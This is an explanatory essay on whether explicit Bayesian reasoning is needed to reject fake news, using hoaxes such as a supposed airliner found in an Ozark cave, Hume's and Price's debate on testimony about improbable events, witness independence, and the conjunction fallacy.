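# Whether Bayesian Reasoning Is Needed to Reject Fake News and Contrived Stories

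## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

Bayesian reasoning is a way of revising beliefs with probability theory. A person starts with an estimate of how likely a claim is, then uses a formula called Bayes' rule to update that estimate when they meet a piece of evidence. Some people hold that anyone who wants to reject fake news and made-up stories reliably has to think like this. Others hold that ordinary care is enough, such as finding out who published the story, looking for other coverage, and asking whether it fits what is known. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the word "Bayesian", which people use for at least three different things.

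A report from November 2026 illustrates the two approaches. A Facebook page called Branson Area Breaking News announced that explorers had found a commercial jet in a cave under the Ozark Mountains of Missouri. The jet had supposedly vanished in 2013 with 212 people aboard and now sat almost intact on the cave floor, with luggage still in the overhead compartments and no trace of the passengers. The known entrances to the cave were far too small for an aircraft. The next day an account on X posted the story. *FAKE Story Says Plane Missing 13 Years Found In Ozark Cave* (2026), a fact-check by Lead Stories, traced it to the Facebook page, whose introduction describes the publisher as a satirical news organization. Lead Stories also found an invisible watermark from an OpenAI tool in the picture of the plane.

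Suppose two readers, an estimator and a checker, see the post on X before any fact-checker has looked at it. The estimator puts the chance of a lost airliner turning up whole inside a cave at well under one in a million. She then asks how much more likely the post would be if the story were true than if it were false, and decides the difference is small, because people invent such posts all the time. The checker makes no estimates. He searches for the story, finds no report of it from a newspaper or aviation authority, clicks through to the Facebook page and reads the introduction. Both reject the report. It is less clear whether the estimator gained anything from her numbers, or whether the checker was doing something Bayesian without knowing it.

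### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare two possibilities. If one story in a hundred of some kind is true, the odds that such a story is true are 1 to 99, meaning one true story for every 99 false ones. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior probability is how likely a person judges the claim to be before considering the evidence, and the prior odds are that probability expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior probability is how likely the person judges the claim to be after considering the evidence.

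Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred stories about long-lost vehicles turning up again is true, and that true stories are ten times as likely as false ones to come with a detailed photograph. The prior odds that a new story of this kind is true are 1 to 99. If it comes with such a photograph, the likelihood ratio is 10, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 99. Among stories with such a photograph, then, ten are true for every 99 that are false, which is 10 out of 109, or about 9%. The photograph makes the story roughly nine times as probable, but the story is still very probably false.

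Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such stories, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. If half of the true stories and 5% of the false ones have a photograph, that leaves 50 true stories and 495 false ones, so about 9% of the stories with a photograph are true (50 out of 545). If only 10% of true stories and 1% of false ones had a photograph, the counts would be 10 and 99, and the share would still be about 9%. The photograph's effect depends only on the ratio between the two rates, which Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, an online tutorial, illustrates with two streams of coloured water mixing at the foot of a waterfall.

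The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If they had been even, the same photograph would have raised the story's probability to about 91%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds. Suppose the reader with odds of 10 to 99 now searches for other coverage and finds none, and that such silence is a hundred times as likely for a false story as for a true one. The odds fall to 1 to 990, a probability of about 0.1%. The checker made the same kind of search without using figures.

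A prior often begins with a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group. Several other stories resemble that of the Ozark jet. Dapcevich (2024), in *New-York-To-Florida Flight Did NOT Disappear Then Land 37 Years Later*, linked the story of a flight lost since 1955 to a 1985 hoax in the *Weekly World News*, an American tabloid. Czopek (2024), in *No, missing ‘Santiago Flight 513’ didn’t land after 35 years*, traced to the same tabloid a story about a plane that supposedly landed in Brazil with 92 skeletons on board, and a search of two news archives and Google found no credible report of it. A reader who knows these stories has some reason to think that lost airliners rarely reappear outside tabloids. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because fact-checkers choose stories that already seem false. The base rate also depends on whether the reader chooses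 "stories of reappearing airliners", "posts by local news pages" or "everything in my feed" as the group, and Bayes' rule does not help with that choice.

People often get problems of this form wrong. In a well-known example, 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is a little over 8, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. According to Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, most doctors estimate the chance at between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right. Those who get it wrong focus on the test result and neglect how common the disease is, a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect. A reader makes the same mistake by reasoning that a real discovery would come with a photograph,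 and this one does, so it is probably real.

### Three things that people call Bayesian

Explicit Bayesian reasoning means putting numbers on priors and likelihood ratios and combining them by Bayes' rule, as someone does who writes down odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies by 10. The numbers can be rough. In an example from Arbital's tutorial, a woman's date had cancelled without explanation. She put the odds that he was worth meeting at 2 to 5, judged that unsuitable men were three times as likely to cancel in that way, and arrived at odds of 2 to 15. She didn't trust the exact figure, but any answer near it led to the same decision, and the exercise stopped her from going back and forth over possible excuses.

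Informal Bayesian reasoning means asking the questions that Bayes' rule suggests, without numbers. In 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself "the most ominous sign". We can see the mistake without figures. An absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no conspiracy than if there is one, so it has to count against a conspiracy, at least a little. The same reasoning applies to the claim that the newspapers' silence about the Ozark jet proves a cover-up. In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Arbital quotes, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that many exceptionally good forecasters know Bayes' theorem but rarely calculate with it. They instead adjust their views repeatedly, in proportion to the weight of the evidence.

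In a third use, "Bayesian" describes a judgement that matches the rule, however the person reached it. Researchers who build models of belief often mean this. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), for instance, models readers as Bayesian reasoners with limited memory who rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. The model is meant to explain why people fall for misinformation, so calling them Bayesian does not imply that they reason well. Even reasoning that matches the rule can lead to a false conclusion. In Nautilus' *Don’t Give Up on Facts*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies notes that it is sensible to be stricter with claims that conflict with one's existing beliefs, but that a person who does this correctly from mistaken beliefs can still accept fake news.

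"Do people need Bayesian reasoning?" is therefore three questions, each with its own test. A single person who rejects false reports well without ever calculating would show that explicit Bayesian reasoning isn't strictly necessary. Tetlock's forecasters come close, though they predicted future events rather than judging dubious news. It is still worth testing whether people who calculate do better than equally careful people who don't. To test informal reasoning, researchers would have to teach one group to ask how likely a story was beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the story were false, teach another group to check sources, and compare the two.

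To test whether people's judgements match Bayes' rule, researchers can collect their priors and likelihood ratios, compute the posterior these imply, and measure how far people's final ratings depart from it. They would then have to check whether the people closest to the rule are also the hardest to fool. A reader whose belief barely changes after seeing a well-documented story may be ignoring the documents, or may suspect that someone forged them. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out the conditions under which apparently faulty updating could be correct updating by a person who doubts the source. Researchers could explain away many departures from the rule if they were free to assume any amount of distrust afterwards, so a fair test needs a separate measure of how far people trusted what they saw.

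### Ordinary critical habits

The alternative to all this is a set of simple checks that use no probability:

- Ask who says so, and what sort of publisher or person that is.
- See who else reports it, if necessary by leaving the page to find out what others say (teachers of this skill call it lateral reading).
- Ask whether it fits what is already known.
- Go back to the original document, photograph or statement.
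- Be wary of a story that seems too good to be true.
- Slow down when a story provokes outrage, or feels perfect.

Most of these are old newsroom rules, and Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how they worked in one case. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, claiming to be an engineer at a food delivery company, alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from those who scored high. The post drew 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. The journalist Casey Newton asked the user for proof and received a photograph of an employee badge and an 18-page technical paper, whose charts and formulas fooled him at first. He then asked for a colleague who could vouch for the paper, but the user had none to offer. Google's Gemini identified the badge image as made or edited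 by Google's own AI. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation.

Newton assigned no probabilities, but his explanation of why the paper fooled him is close to informal Bayesian reasoning. For most of his career, such a document would have seemed credible because hardly anyone would spend so long on a prank, whereas AI can now produce one in minutes. In the formula's terms, an elaborate document has become more probable if the story is false, so its likelihood ratio has dropped. The habits also took time, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of DoorDash had already denounced the practices in the post before Platformer declared it a hoax.

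### False, contrived, and true but surprising

False news, contrived stories and satire are easily confused. False news is an untrue report presented as news, whether through carelessness, honest error or design. A contrived story is one that someone has made up or arranged to be believed. It need not look like news; the Reddit post was written as a confession. The Ozark jet story is harder to classify because it was satire on its home page, where it had a notice attached, but became false news for readers on X who had never seen the notice. Whether a false report is deliberate matters for judging evidence, because a person who sets out to deceive can choose details with the reader's checks in mind, such as a forged badge, which does not usually accompany an honest mistake.

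Some surprising reports are true. In March 2025 an account in the name of Michael Waltz, the US national security adviser, added Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of *The Atlantic*, to a group chat on the messaging app Signal, where senior officials appeared to be planning air strikes on Yemen. DW's *Secret US military plans leaked on group chat* (2025) quotes an article in which Goldberg wrote that he had "very strong doubts that this text group was real". According to CJR, a magazine about journalism, he suspected a trap, though he was struck by how good the mimicry was. Then the chat gave operational details hours ahead, the strikes took place, and the White House confirmed that the messages appeared authentic. Goldberg had good reason for his low prior, but a hoaxer would have been very unlikely to know the details of a secret attack in advance. The evidence therefore had a large likelihood ratio,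 which can overturn even a very low prior.

Such reports are not rare. The essayist Gwern argues in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that enough extreme events happen in the world to fill all news coverage. A reader who dismisses every report that sounds odd will therefore dismiss many true ones.

That is also an error, and it leads people to miss warnings and ignore honest witnesses. After the theft of the French crown jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, many people decided that a sharply dressed figure in a news photograph of the scene was AI-generated. Michigan Public's *Fedora man unmasked* (2025) reports that he was a 15-year-old visitor in a fedora. Software makes the same mistake. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them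 said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. Lead Stories used this detector on the Ozark picture, but the satire notice supports the verdict on the jet without it. A positive result from a detector is one more piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio, and does not prove that an image was made or edited with AI.

Counting only one of the errors gives misleading results. Someone who calls every story false will be right 99 times in 100 about the lost vehicles in the worked example, but only 10 times in 100 in a feed where nine stories out of ten are true, despite having no skill at telling true from false in either case. Researchers therefore separate discernment, which is how much more accurate a person rates true stories than false ones, from response bias, which is a general tendency to call stories true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are.

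### The three positions and the evidence that bears on them

The first position is that people need the formula, because without it they misjudge evidence as the doctors misjudged the mammograms. The second is that the habits are enough, because people reach the right verdict with simple checks that don't involve probability. The third falls between these two and holds that the habits work because they approximate the formula. On this view, asking whether a story fits what is known serves as a prior, and asking who else reports it serves as a likelihood ratio.

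Sometimes one writer leans towards more than one of these positions. The science writer John Horgan, quoted in the blog post *Horgan on Bayes*, thinks the world would be better if more people adopted Bayesian reasoning, but also that the theorem is "just a codification of common sense". *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022) supports the case for habits. It argues that a little reasoning helps a lot, and notes that more analytical thinkers are less prone to superstition and conspiracy theories. That finding fits either position, because analytical thinkers might be weighing probabilities or simply checking more. *Against strong bayesianism* includes a dialogue in which a practical Bayesian drops one demand of the theory after another and falls back on common sense. Caulfield, in *Doubt Versus a Bayesian Outlook*, takes the middle view. He describes fact-checking as a series of small shifts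 between plausible and probable, and holds that a Bayesian approach is "not really about the math".

The middle view and the view that habits suffice lead to much the same conduct, so ordinary hoaxes like the Ozark jet don't show which is right. Cases where a habit and the formula give different answers are more informative. Goldberg would have kept doubting the chat after the strikes had begun if he had strictly waited for a second source, but not if he had weighed the likelihoods. A forger who supplies a fake second source creates the opposite problem, because the same rule would lead a reader to accept a false story. The reader then has to ask how easily someone could have faked the confirmation.

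The kinds of evidence that bear on this dispute vary in strength. Probability theory can establish what a person ought to conclude from given priors and likelihood ratios, but not how people actually reach good conclusions. If experiments show that people with no training can tell true stories from false ones fairly well, it is hard to maintain that explicit calculation is strictly necessary. Surveys can show whether people who are good at probability are harder to fool, but such people may also be better educated or more reflective, and either could be the real cause. Trials that randomly assign people to training avoid this problem. The most informative trials would compare lessons in probability with lessons in checking, test both groups on the same stories, and count true reports wrongly rejected as well as false ones believed. Cases in which people have openly applied Bayes' rule to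 a disputed claim have no comparison group, but they show how much the answer depends on who chooses the numbers.

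## What probability theory says about reports of unlikely events

Philosophers and mathematicians worked out much of the theory of improbable reports while arguing about miracles. In his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, Hume wrote, he would compare the probability that the speaker was lying or mistaken with the probability that it had really happened, and reject the less probable. He reasoned the same way about events that are merely strange, and thought that an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze was right to disbelieve the first reports of frost.

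For some kinds of report, the maxim is good advice. The philosopher Peter Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, describes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took it, 999 of the 1,000 with the condition would test positive, but so would 999,999 people without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Hume's maxim also implies that the positive result is probably wrong, because a mistaken test (1 in 1,000) is far more probable than the condition (1 in a million). Millican finds that most people guess the result is probably right, and he credits Hume with anticipating base-rate neglect by more than two centuries.

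### Price and the newspaper

Richard Price, a British moral philosopher and expert on insurance mathematics, thought the maxim was false. After Thomas Bayes died, Price prepared Bayes's essay on chances for publication and wrote about half of the published version himself. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that he did so to refute Hume. In one of Price's worked examples, a die with a huge number of sides has given the same result a million times in a row. In 1767 he applied the same figures to the tides. Even after a million tides without a failure, the odds on the next one might be no better than about 1.6 million to 1, in which case we should expect a failure in the next 1.6 million tides.

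Long experience without an exception justifies a very low prior probability, but not zero. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, so a person who held one could never learn that they were wrong. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, John Earman (1993) points out that scientists spend many hours and a good deal of money looking for proton decay, which would be hard to understand if they gave it no chance merely because nobody had seen it.

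Price's better-known objection concerns newspapers, which mostly report things that were improbable beforehand. Suppose a paper is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon facts, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each is less probable than a mistake by the paper, so a reader who followed Hume's maxim would reject all nine, even though about six would be true. In the extreme case of a lottery, any particular number is very unlikely to win, yet we believe the paper when it prints the result, and we don't believe it less when more tickets are sold.

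Millican's modern equivalent is BBC radio's announcement in April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up stopped the leading horses at the 23rd fence. Even if one such announcement in 20 contained a mistake, a mistake would have been far more probable beforehand than that exact sequence of events. Listeners rightly believed the report anyway, although every added detail made the whole story less probable.

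### One witness and 10,000 tickets

The genetic test and the newspaper are both fairly reliable sources reporting something improbable, yet we should doubt the test and believe the newspaper. An imaginary lottery with 10,000 tickets shows why. A witness to the draw answers questions about it correctly 99% of the time. Someone asks her which ticket won, and she says 267.

In a million such draws, ticket 267 wins about 100 times, and the witness reports this correctly 99 times. In the other 999,900 draws she makes 9,999 mistakes. Each time there are 9,999 wrong numbers she could give, so if she is equally likely to give any of them, she wrongly names 267 only about once. She is therefore right 99 of the 100 times she names 267, and her report is 99% credible. In odds form, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01/9,999, or almost a million, which gives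 posterior odds of 99 to 1. Selling more tickets would lower the prior odds but raise the likelihood ratio by the same factor, because a mistaken witness would have more wrong numbers to choose from, so Price's newspaper reader can ignore the size of the lottery.

Now someone asks the same witness whether 267 won, and she says yes. She still correctly says yes 99 times in the million draws. But when another ticket has won, the only mistake she can make is to say yes, so all 9,999 of her mistakes in those draws are now false reports that 267 won. Only 99 of her 10,098 yeses are true, or about 1%. The genetic test is of this kind, and so is the taxi-cab problem that psychologists use, in which a witness says which of two colours a cab was.

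An open question doesn't protect the listener if the witness has a motive to lie. Suppose she never makes an honest mistake but lies 1% of the time, and always names 267 when she lies, perhaps because she holds that ticket. In the million draws, she names 267 truthfully about 100 times and falsely 9,999 times, so her report of it again has only about a 1% chance of being true. Even if only one in a hundred of her lies named 267, the report would be about as likely to be false as true.

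| What the witness is asked, and how she goes wrong | True reports that 267 won, per million draws | False reports that 267 won | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ticket won? Her errors fall evenly on all the numbers | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Which ticket won? One error in a hundred names 267 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Which ticket won? Every lie names 267 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Did 267 win? | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

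Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), reprints a similar calculation that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. A witness who deceives one time in ten reports which number was drawn from an urn of a thousand. If he doesn't care which number he names, his report that 79 was drawn has a 90% probability of being true. If he has bet on 79, and so would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 7.5%.

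The chance that 267 wins is the same in every row of the table, so the event's improbability cannot explain why only some of the reports are incredible. Improbability discredits a report when false reports would tend to describe that particular event. Price conceded something close to this when he wrote that improbabilities affect our trust in testimony chiefly through "their tendency to influence the principles of deceit in the human mind". People who want attention or converts tend to report wonders, but they have no such reason to report one lottery number over another.

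The same distinction applies to news. A report that a particular woman in Branson won $4,310 at bingo last Tuesday describes something very improbable, but hardly anyone would invent exactly that. The story of the jet in the Ozark cave is also improbable, but people like to invent such stories, as the earlier tabloid tales of vanished airliners show. That tendency is a more important reason to doubt the jet story than its improbability.

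A source's overall accuracy does not determine how far to trust a given report. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, imagines a newspaper that prints the result of a daily draw with four possible outcomes. Outcome B is 100 times rarer than A, C is 100 times rarer than B, and D is 100 times rarer than C. The newspaper is right 97% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly. Its reports of A are true 99.99% of the time, its reports of B 49%, its reports of C about 1%, and its reports of D less than 0.01%. Hume was right that reports of rarer events are less credible in this case, but a reader who applied his maxim would demand too much by a factor of three, because the newspaper can print any of three wrong outcomes. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the factor is 999.

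Millican therefore revises the maxim. Testimony can make an improbable event credible only if a false report of *that event*, supposing it had not happened, would be even less probable than the event. The reader has to ask how often a source like this would make this particular report if it were false, rather than how often the source is wrong in general.

### Several witnesses

Suppose the prior odds against a claim are a trillion to one, and several witnesses are each asked whether it happened, yes or no. Each witness is right 99% of the time, so each yes has a likelihood ratio of 99. If the witnesses are independent, these ratios multiply. Six yeses multiply the odds in the claim's favour by about 940 billion, which leaves it slightly less probable than not. A seventh brings the odds to about 93 to 1 in its favour.

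The mathematician Charles Babbage used this result against Hume in 1838. He argued that however improbable a miracle is, enough independent witnesses could establish it, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough: the witnesses need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Suppose a witness would say yes 60% of the time if the event had happened and 55% of the time if it had not. One such witness provides almost no evidence, but 318 independent ones, all saying yes, would also outweigh odds of a trillion to one against the event.

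Independence here means that, once we fix whether the event happened, knowing one witness's answer doesn't help us predict another's. If six of the seven witnesses only repeat the first, their reports add no evidence, and the combined likelihood ratio is 99 instead of 93 trillion. The claim then has about one chance in ten billion of being true. The first letter to the Corinthians mentions 500 people who saw Jesus after his death, but *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) points out that this is one report of 500 witnesses, not 500 reports. The X post about the Ozark jet and the Facebook post it came from also count as one source, as do fifty websites that rewrite the same press release.

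Even a suspicion of copying limits how much witnesses' testimony can support a claim. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that some shared source would lead all the witnesses to assert it anyway. Then the probability of unanimous testimony to a falsehood is at least one in a thousand, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however many witnesses there are. To overcome odds of a trillion to one against the claim, a reader would have to be almost certain that no such source existed. Agreement on odd details can make a shared source seem more likely. Many people who say that aliens abducted them describe similar captors and medical examinations. Earman takes the resemblance as a sign of how far television and other media have shaped the stories, though physical evidence, such as a piece of a flying saucer, would sway him.

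Arif Ahmed argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that witnesses who have never communicated may still not be independent. He imagines honest, sceptical observers in sealed cells around a stage, unable to copy one another, who each write down that a man walked across a tank of water. If the man was performing an illusion good enough to fool the first observer, it was probably good enough to fool the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of such an illusion is one in a thousand and that of a real miracle is one in a trillion. Either would lead every observer to write the same thing, so however many reports we collect, the illusion remains a billion times as probable as the miracle. The reports do rule out that a single observer imagined it. Likewise, a thousand people who have watched the same doctored video are not independent witnesses to what it shows.

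In such a case, a different kind of evidence is more useful than further reports of the same kind. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests witnesses who helped to build the stage, or who stood beneath the tank and saw no trickery. They might share an error too, but a trick that fools people in front of the stage may not fool someone under the tank. For the same reason, a reader who doubts a photograph learns more by calling the sheriff's office than by finding the photograph on ten more pages.

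Reports can also describe events that are ordinary separately but improbable together. Laplace considered two witnesses, one of whom saw a man dead two weeks ago while the other saw him alive yesterday. Neither sight is unusual, and some writers had argued that we should therefore believe both witnesses. Laplace answered with an example of two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Somebody draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, report a white ball at the first draw and a white ball at the second. For both to be right, a white ball must have been put in with the million black ones and then drawn out again. The probability of this, given their reports, is about 1 in 222,000, although it would be 81% that both were right if they were reporting on separate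 pairs of urns. When two credible reports together imply something very unlikely, a reader should suspect that one of them is wrong.

### Earman's criticism of Hume and Millican's defence

Earman thinks Hume's essay adds almost nothing to this analysis. He reads Hume's maxim as the principle that testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more probable than not given that testimony, which he calls an "unhelpful tautology". He also accuses Hume of treating uniform experience as if it gave miracles a probability of zero, and of failing to see how strongly independent witnesses can support a miracle claim.

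Earman is equally critical of the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Hume's defenders often draw from the essay. Peter Annet, another critic of miracles, had already written that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Hume's opponents also agreed that a miracle needed very strong evidence, and some believed they had it.

Bayes' rule can give a precise meaning to the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Evidence makes a claim more probable than not when its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the claim. Evidence can meet that standard without looking remarkable, so it is a mistake to read the saying as a demand for dramatic evidence. The lottery witness's report of "267", spoken in an ordinary voice, has a likelihood ratio of almost a million, whereas a spectacular photograph of a jet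 in a cave is very weak evidence if hoaxers can easily make one.

Millican replies that Earman has misread the maxim. In his view, Hume was comparing two separate quantities: how often testimony of a certain kind is false, whatever it is about (*f*), and how probable the reported event is (*m*). The probability that the event happens and the witness reports it truly is *m*(1 − *f*). The probability that it does not happen and the witness reports it falsely is (1 − *m*)*f*. The true report is more probable exactly when *f* is smaller than *m*. This is Hume's maxim as Millican reads it, and it is not a tautology. The same principle gave the right answer about the genetic test.

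According to Millican, Hume did not give miracles a probability of zero. In a letter of 1761, Hume wrote that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one, and Millican notes that Earman leaves this clause out when discussing the passage. For the testimony of many witnesses to be strong evidence, the witnesses must be independent and we must know that they are. When believers report a miracle that favours their own religion, some shared influence is nearly always a more reasonable guess than independence.

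Millican's reading of Hume is the stronger one, because it explains why Hume speaks of weighing the testimony "considered apart and in itself". But the maxim he recovers is true only in a narrow class of cases, as he admits. It assumes that a witness is equally likely to be wrong whatever she reports, yet a person looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight is more likely to mistake a log for a monster than the reverse. Without that assumption, only the revised maxim is left, and nobody can apply it without knowing how often people falsely report the thing in question. Earman reaches a similar conclusion. He shares Hume's disbelief in miracles and alien abductions, but says that only "difficult and delicate empirical investigations" of collective hysteria and of particular cases could justify it. Both men leave the question to be decided by studying how people come to tell such stories.

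### Whether the formula corrected common sense

Common sense gave the right answer in the lottery case. Newspaper readers believed the printed number long before anyone could show why they should. They would also have been wary of a witness with a stake in the result. As Laplace wrote, "Common sense tells us that this interest ought to inspire distrust", and the mathematics lets us calculate how much. Hume went wrong by replacing ordinary judgement with an explicit rule that was too strict. Price exposed the fault with an example, and later writers used the formula to locate it. This history supports the view that good habits of judgement come first and that the theory mostly explains them.

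The formula corrects people's errors in the yes-or-no cases. If Millican is right about how most people react to the genetic test, they make a large error that counting cases removes. The formula can also correct their sense of scale. Police officers and lawyers know that witnesses influence one another, but it is much less obvious that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared source makes the millionth witness worthless. These corrections require figures that a reader of the news seldom has. Without them, the formula cannot settle a dispute either. Earman points out that a believer and a sceptic who assign different probabilities to deception can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about whether a miracle took place.

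Knowing the theory also doesn't guarantee that a person will use it well. Price had spent about two years with Bayes's essay and was the first person to apply its theory. He held that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that any event he honestly reports happened, however unlikely it was. He gave the example of a person who draws a black ball in the dark from a heap of 100, and wrote that the odds are the same whether the heap holds 33 black balls or only one. If the witness mistakes either colour for the other one time in ten, this is wrong because it neglects the base rate. With one black ball in the heap, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the report has about an 8% chance of being true.

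## What probability theory says about invented stories

The witnesses in Price's and Laplace's examples each reported a single fact, such as a winning number or the colour of a ball. People who invent stories usually add causes, names and other details, which they can fit to what their listeners already believe. A listener then has to decide how much the details should count and think of the ways someone could have made the story up.

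### The chatroom and the ambulance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose tutorial on Bayes' rule supplied the mammogram example, describes a mistake of his own in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. A man in an internet chatroom asked for advice for a friend who had called an ambulance because of sudden chest pains. The paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that homeless people in New York sometimes called ambulances to get somewhere warm, and that the crews had to take them to hospital every time or risk a lawsuit. But he also remembered times when symptoms had alarmed him but not his doctors, and the doctors had always been right. He replied that if the paramedics had said it was nothing, it must be nothing. The man later said that his friend had made the whole thing up.

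Yudkowsky decided that he had ignored a clue. His explanation had felt "a little forced", a sign that either the story or his beliefs about ambulances were wrong. He defines a rationalist's strength as the "ability to be more confused by fiction than by reality", and adds that someone who can explain any outcome equally well has no knowledge. In terms of Bayes' rule, if a person's beliefs make an odd event equally probable in a true story and an invented one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the event gives them no reason to doubt the story.

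Readers who commented on *Your Strength as a Rationalist* objected that true events can also look odd. The patient might have refused to go, or the crew might have had to leave for a major car crash. One reader compared strange anecdotes to bug reports, which a programmer shouldn't dismiss just because he can't reproduce the fault. Yudkowsky described a similar case in the comments. A friend of his saw half-circles with their left sides missing, then had a severe headache. Yudkowsky feared a stroke and couldn't understand why a medical advice line told her only to see a doctor in the next day or two. She had a migraine. Her account was true, and he was confused because he didn't know the symptoms of migraine.

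The readers also disagreed about base rates. One argued that chest pains are common and that a stranger had no reason to lie about them. Another replied that he came across lies on the internet far more often than chest pains. The relevant base rate is how often people who ask strangers for urgent medical advice are repeating a made-up story. Suppose it is one time in 20, and that crews leave the patient at home in 2% of genuine cases but in 20% of invented ones, because people who make up such stories don't know the rules and need a reason why the patient isn't in hospital. If the crew left the patient at home, the odds that the story is invented rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or from 5% to about 34%.

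On these figures, the oddity should have made Yudkowsky much more suspicious, but the story would still probably be true. Even 34% may be too high, because a man the crew had taken to hospital would not need to ask a chatroom what to do, so genuine requests like this come disproportionately from cases where something went wrong. Several readers said the best reply was to send the friend to hospital whether or not one believed him.

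Yudkowsky noticed the oddity because he knew something about ambulances. To doubt the story, he needed only to ask whether someone making it up would be more likely than a real patient to describe such a crew. The formula shows how much to doubt the story, but only with figures that nobody in the chatroom had. One reader thought Yudkowsky's real mistake was not considering that the story might be a lie.

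### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

By the conjunction rule, the probability that two claims are both true cannot be higher than the probability that either one is true. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. If a story has five independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the details tend to be true or false together, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 80%.

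People often judge a description to be more probable when a fitting detail is added, although an added detail can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The students chose the second description 85% of the time, though it cannot be the more probable one. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to people judging how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is. When they left out her character and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided the error.

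The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller more probable. Asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% of students chose the feminist bank teller.

Training in statistics helped only sometimes. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two descriptions. But when the descriptions appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, compared with 89% of students with no training. The doctoral students knew the rule but didn't notice that it applied. News readers face a harder task, because a detailed story rarely comes with a plain version for comparison.

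Professional knowledge did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank patients' possible symptoms by probability. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians whom the researchers asked, 60 had understood that the patient could also have other symptoms.

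Other experiments used material closer to news. Students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police were investigating. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. For another group, the statement about the killing added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it above drug addiction, although it excludes every other motive. Students also estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Their average estimate was 2.2%, while others gave 3.1% for a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

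At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a 0.47% chance to both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. A reader of *Burdensome Details*, an online essay, argued that a more complicated scenario can sometimes reasonably get the higher estimate, as in this case. The first group may not have thought of an invasion. If so, their estimate was too low, and the second group learned from the added detail about a danger they might have missed. This defence doesn't apply to the physicians, who saw the single symptom and the combination in the same list.

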